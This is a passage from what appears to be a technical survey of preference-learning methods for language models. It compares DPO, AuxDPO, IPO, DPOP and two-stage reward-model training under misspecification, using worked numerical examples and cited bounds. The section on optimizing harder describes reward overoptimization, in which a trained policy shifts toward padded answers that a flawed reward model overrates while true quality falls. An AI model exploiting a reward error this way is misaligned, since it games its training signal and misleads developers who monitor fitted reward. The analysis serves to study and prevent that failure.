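|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, ten times as many comparisons of A with C | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| Two-stage training on the true reward | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

With the skewed counts, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average true reward below that of the starting policy. The calculation uses the exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss, so neither noise nor poor optimization caused this. Earlier work had argued that DPO needs a reference policy that gives every response a reasonable probability, but here each response has a probability of one third, so poor coverage isn't the cause either.

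Two popular variants of DPO fail in the same direction as DPO. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP adds a penalty that encourages a higher likelihood for chosen responses. With the skewed counts, Gopalan and colleagues report θ = 0.10 and an average reward of 0.97 for both. These policies do less damage than DPO's because they stay closer to the starting policy.

If the second stage of two-stage training uses the true reward and finds the best policy in the class, it can't lower the average reward, whatever the policy class. The objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty. The starting policy has no penalty, so its objective equals its average reward. The best policy's objective is at least as high, and its average reward is its objective plus its penalty.

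### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a change to DPO, called AuxDPO, that aims for the two-stage policy without training a reward model. It relies on the fact that a policy with few parameters can act on only part of a reward. When θ moves slightly from its starting point, the average reward changes in proportion to

Σ π_ref(a) · r(a) · ∇log π_ref(a),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. In the example, ∇log π_ref is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the sum is (r(A) − r(B))/3. Adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B, or changing the reward of C, has no effect on it.

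AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable δ(a) to the implicit reward of each response in the DPO loss. It requires the δ values to have no first-order effect on the policy, so that

Σ π_ref(a) · δ(a) · ∇log π_ref(a) = 0.

The vectors δ that satisfy this equation form the null space of a matrix built from the policy's gradients. Near the starting policy, θ and δ together can represent any reward, so the misspecification disappears. The fit puts the part of the reward that the policy can act on into θ and the rest into δ, which the developer discards after training.

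In the example, the equation requires δ(A) = δ(B). The true reward then splits into

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

At β = 1, the first part gives θ = −0.5 for any mix of comparisons that determines all the rewards. The second part substitutes for the missing indicator for C. The resulting policy chooses B 51% of the time and has an average true reward of 1.20, which is higher than DPO's under both sets of counts.

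The guarantee behind AuxDPO applies only when β is large. For any tolerance, a large enough β puts AuxDPO's θ within a constant times that tolerance of the two-stage optimum for the true reward. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.50, while the exact optimum is −1.00. They differ because moving θ in either direction also makes C less likely, and the first-order calculation omits this benefit, which is proportional to θ². At β = 10 the two values are close, at −0.050 and −0.053, but even the exact optimum barely changes the policy, raising the average reward only from 1 to 1.018.

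With real data, a developer can't sum over all possible responses. AuxDPO instead gives each of the 2n responses in n comparisons its own δ and adds the penalty

λ · ‖ (1/2n) Σ δ(a) · ∇log π_ref(a) ‖²,

where the sum runs over the responses in the dataset. A large model has many more weights than the dataset has responses, so the gradients are almost certainly linearly independent. In that case only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly on the dataset, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore apply the penalty softly to one batch at a time, add a term that rewards nonzero δ, and cap each δ at 1. The cap matters because each response usually appears in just one comparison, so unlimited δ values could fit every label perfectly. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the language-model experiments don't test the theorem directly.

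The main experiment trained Llama3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with ten answer choices each. In the out-of-domain test, the training data was UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. In the in-domain test, it was comparisons between right and wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions, with a fifth of the questions held out for testing. Before this training, the model scored 25.37%.

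| Method | Out of domain | In domain |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

In the out-of-domain test, DPO did worse than the untrained model in five of the ten subjects listed, while AuxDPO did better than the untrained model in all ten. But in a separate test of whether models gave the better answer a higher probability, IPO beat AuxDPO for the 1-billion-parameter Llama3.2 trained out of domain. AuxDPO did clearly better than DPO when training changed only the last block of the network or a small adapter, where having too few parameters should hurt DPO most.

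AuxDPO's twelve-point gain over DPO is large, but correcting for misspecification may not account for all of it. The δ values can also absorb mislabelled or unusual comparisons, which would help even if the policy class were large enough. Running AuxDPO without the null-space penalty would help separate the two effects. The experiments also include no two-stage baseline, so they don't show how close AuxDPO gets to the policy it is meant to approximate. AuxDPO uses about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

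### When the reward model is wrong too

The comparison so far favors the two-stage route because it assumes that the first stage learns the true reward. A developer whose reward class is too small loses that advantage. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens with unlimited data and exact optimization when the reward class, the policy class or both are too small. We can calculate most of their cases using A, B and C, with equal counts and β = 1. The small reward class is (θ, −θ, 0), the small policy class is the one-parameter policy, and the full classes are unrestricted.

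| Reward class | Policy class | Two-stage average reward | DPO average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Full | Small | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| Small | Full | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Small | Small | 1.17 | 1.17 |

If only the policy class is too small, the two-stage route is always at least as good. It learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available, while DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels. If only the reward class is too small, DPO is always at least as good, because it never uses the faulty reward model and its own class contains the right answer. (Shi and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the average reward when they compare policies. That lowers the numbers but leaves the winner in each row unchanged.)

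If the reward class and the policy class are both too small, and the policies' implicit rewards are exactly the reward class, then fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy against it gives the same policy as DPO. Both methods maximize the same likelihood over the same rewards, so the first stage finds DPO's implicit reward. The second stage then returns DPO's policy, because that is the best policy for that reward. A separate reward model therefore helps against misspecification only if it can represent something that the policy's implicit reward can't.

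When both classes are too small and they differ, either route can produce the better policy. The proofs construct an example of each outcome, though some are contrived. In one, the two-stage route scores 0.729 against 0.667 because its reward class contains a single reward that happens to be useful. In another, the larger reward class contains a reward that fits the labels better than any implicit reward does, yet it leads to a slightly worse policy than DPO's. The gap is only about 0.000005, but it shows that a better fit to the labels need not produce a better policy.

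Collecting new comparisons during training can improve on both routes. Online DPO draws each pair from the current policy and asks for a fresh label. In the example where both classes are small, it settles at θ ≈ −0.87, with an average reward of 1.36 instead of 1.17. Shi and colleagues show why this works: improving the KL-regularized true objective is equivalent to reducing the squared error in the implicit reward gaps on pairs drawn from the current policy. Online DPO only approximates this reduction, because σ compresses large gaps. Shi and colleagues also give an example with two equally good responses in which online DPO stays at the same poor policy as ordinary DPO.

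### Do the bounds favor DPO?

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) reach a conclusion that looks more favorable to DPO. They study linear rewards with d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose some reward in the class is within ε of the true reward for every response. Their upper bounds on the loss of average true reward, compared with the best possible policy, contain these terms, and each bound also includes the loss due to the KL penalty.

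| Route | Sampling error, up to constants and log factors | Error from misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | √(d_R/n) | 2ε |
| DPO | d_P/(βn) | The smaller of 2ε and a constant times β · KL(best policy in the class ‖ best policy overall) |

For the two-stage route, the 2ε term remains no matter how much data the developer collects. For DPO, both terms shrink as n grows if the developer sets β proportional to 1/√n and the KL divergence stays bounded.

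But these are upper bounds, so a larger bound doesn't prove a larger loss. Nika and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains the best KL-regularized policy for the true reward. This is the row of the earlier table with a small reward class and a full policy class, where DPO does better anyway. Without this assumption, lowering β need not help. With the skewed counts, DPO's implicit reward is (0.40, −0.40, 0) for every β, so θ = 0.40/β. As β falls towards zero, the probability of choosing A approaches 1 and the policy's average reward approaches 1, although the one-parameter class contains policies with an average reward of almost 2.

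The two-stage bound may also be too optimistic. The term 2ε is the most a policy can lose if the fitted reward is within ε of the true one everywhere, but maximum likelihood may choose another reward in the class. Suppose three responses have lengths of 0, 0.1 and 1 and true rewards of 0.05, 0 and 1. The reward 0.91 × length is within about 0.09 of the truth for all three. If labellers compare only the first two, they slightly prefer the shorter one. The best fit that keeps rewards between 0 and 1, as Nika and colleagues require, then gives length a weight of zero, so the policy stays at the reference. If the reference is uniform, the policy loses 0.65 compared with always choosing the third response, which is more than 2ε = 0.18. The bound therefore seems to need a further condition on which pairs labellers compare.

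### Which class is more likely to be too small

The reward model is often much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. But they argue that a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size. The reward model only scores finished responses. Even a simple reward can produce a complicated policy, because the policy writes one token at a time and must account for how good the rest of the response is likely to be after each one.

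The same difference affects how much data each route needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so its squared error is at most of order √(k log d/n). DPO's implicit reward must also include the expected value of the second token, which depends on all d features, so its error is at least of order d/n. This puts DPO at a disadvantage, but the bounds prove it only for moderate n. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, DPO's lower bound exceeds the reward model's upper bound only below about 200,000 comparisons.

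Shi and colleagues also tested the main cases with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and weakened the learned reward by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage route did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward was weak or when both were. These results match the theory, but they come from three runs per setting. Online DPO also collects new labelled pairs as it trains, so the methods differ in their data as well as their model classes.

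Larger studies that Shi and colleagues cite show a similar pattern. Two-stage training beat DPO when it had a perfect reward signal, but lost when its reward model was a GPT-2 Large trained for only three passes over the data. The most useful measurement for a developer choosing between the two methods is probably the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses.

### Optimizing harder

A reward error of fixed size can do little harm while the policy is close to the reference and a great deal once it moves further away. Suppose the reference policy writes three types of answer. Ordinary answers have a true reward of 0, good answers have a true reward of 1, and padded answers look thorough but have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives padded answers a 2. The table applies the formula for π* as β falls and the policy moves further from the reference.

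| β | Ordinary | Good | Padded | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 72.8% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 86.9% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 88.7% | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 76.7% | 22.8% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The reward model overrates padded answers by 2 in every row. This error adds only 0.002 to the average fitted reward under the reference policy, but 1.96 at β = 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a padded answer over a good one by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The average fitted reward rises throughout, so a developer who monitors only that number sees steady progress. Zhu and colleagues note that 2022 experiments with trained reward models found the same rise and fall in true reward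 during policy training, which researchers call overoptimization.

Held-out comparisons from the reference policy would hardly reveal the problem, since only about 0.2% of them contain a padded answer.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a general version of this calculation. He writes the fitted reward as α · (true quality) + (1 − α) · (spurious feature). Two-stage training then multiplies each response's reference probability by

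exp( [α · quality + (1 − α) · spurious feature] / β ),

so lowering β strengthens the selection for both parts. Whether quality suffers depends on how the two parts are related among the responses that the reference policy can write. If high-quality responses also score highest on the spurious feature, optimizing harder does no harm.

Gans suggests keeping the KL penalty strong when the reward may be wrong. In the example, a policy that always gives padded answers incurs a penalty of 6.9β, and one that always gives good answers incurs 0.7β. The padded answers' extra fitted reward of 1 outweighs this difference when β is below about 0.16. The penalty depends only on how rare a response is, so it would discourage an equally rare but excellent answer just as much.

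He also recommends leaving the language model unchanged in some cases and selecting among its responses when someone uses it. This preserves flexibility if the developer's goals change, but it doesn't correct a faulty score. Picking the highest-scoring of ten responses from the reference policy gives a padded answer 1% of the time, and picking from 1,000 gives one 63% of the time.

### What pessimism can correct

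Pessimism means judging a whole policy, as Liu and colleagues judge single responses, by a low but plausible estimate of its reward. Zhu and colleagues first build a confidence set, which contains every θ close enough to the estimate θ̂ to be consistent with the data. They then choose the policy whose worst average reward over that set is highest. For linear rewards, this worst case equals

(φ̄ − v)ᵀθ̂ − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖,

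where φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, v is a fixed reference vector, Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the compared pairs, and f sets the size of the confidence set. Subtracting v is necessary because comparisons determine rewards only relative to one another. The second term is large when the policy relies on directions in feature space that the comparisons barely cover. With suitable coverage of the best policy, the chosen policy's expected shortfall falls like 1/√n.

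Pessimism works well against chance errors. Suppose labellers compared padded answers only four times and happened to favor them, producing the fitted reward of 2. If each label has a variance of about 0.2, the standard error is 1/√(4 × 0.2), or 1.1, and the lower 95% limit is −0.2. If many comparisons have established the reward of 1 for good answers, a pessimistic developer correctly chooses good answers.

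Now suppose labellers reliably mistake padding for substance across 4,000 such comparisons. The standard error falls to 0.035 and the lower limit rises to 1.93, so the pessimistic developer chooses padded answers.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward is linear in the known features, so that the confidence set probably contains it. If the true reward is not linear in those features, the set shrinks around the best fit instead, as the confidence intervals for θ did. Missing features also distort the measure of coverage. If a padded answer has the same features as thousands of detailed and useful ones, the second term can be small even though labellers have never seen a padded answer.

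A developer could subtract a further allowance for misfit, but cannot determine its size from the confidence set. New labels on the trained policy's own responses are more informative. At β = 0.25, about 18% of pairs drawn from the policy contain a padded answer, compared with 0.2% at the start. A few hundred new comparisons would therefore reveal the error while the average true reward is still 0.89, if the labellers can recognize padding.
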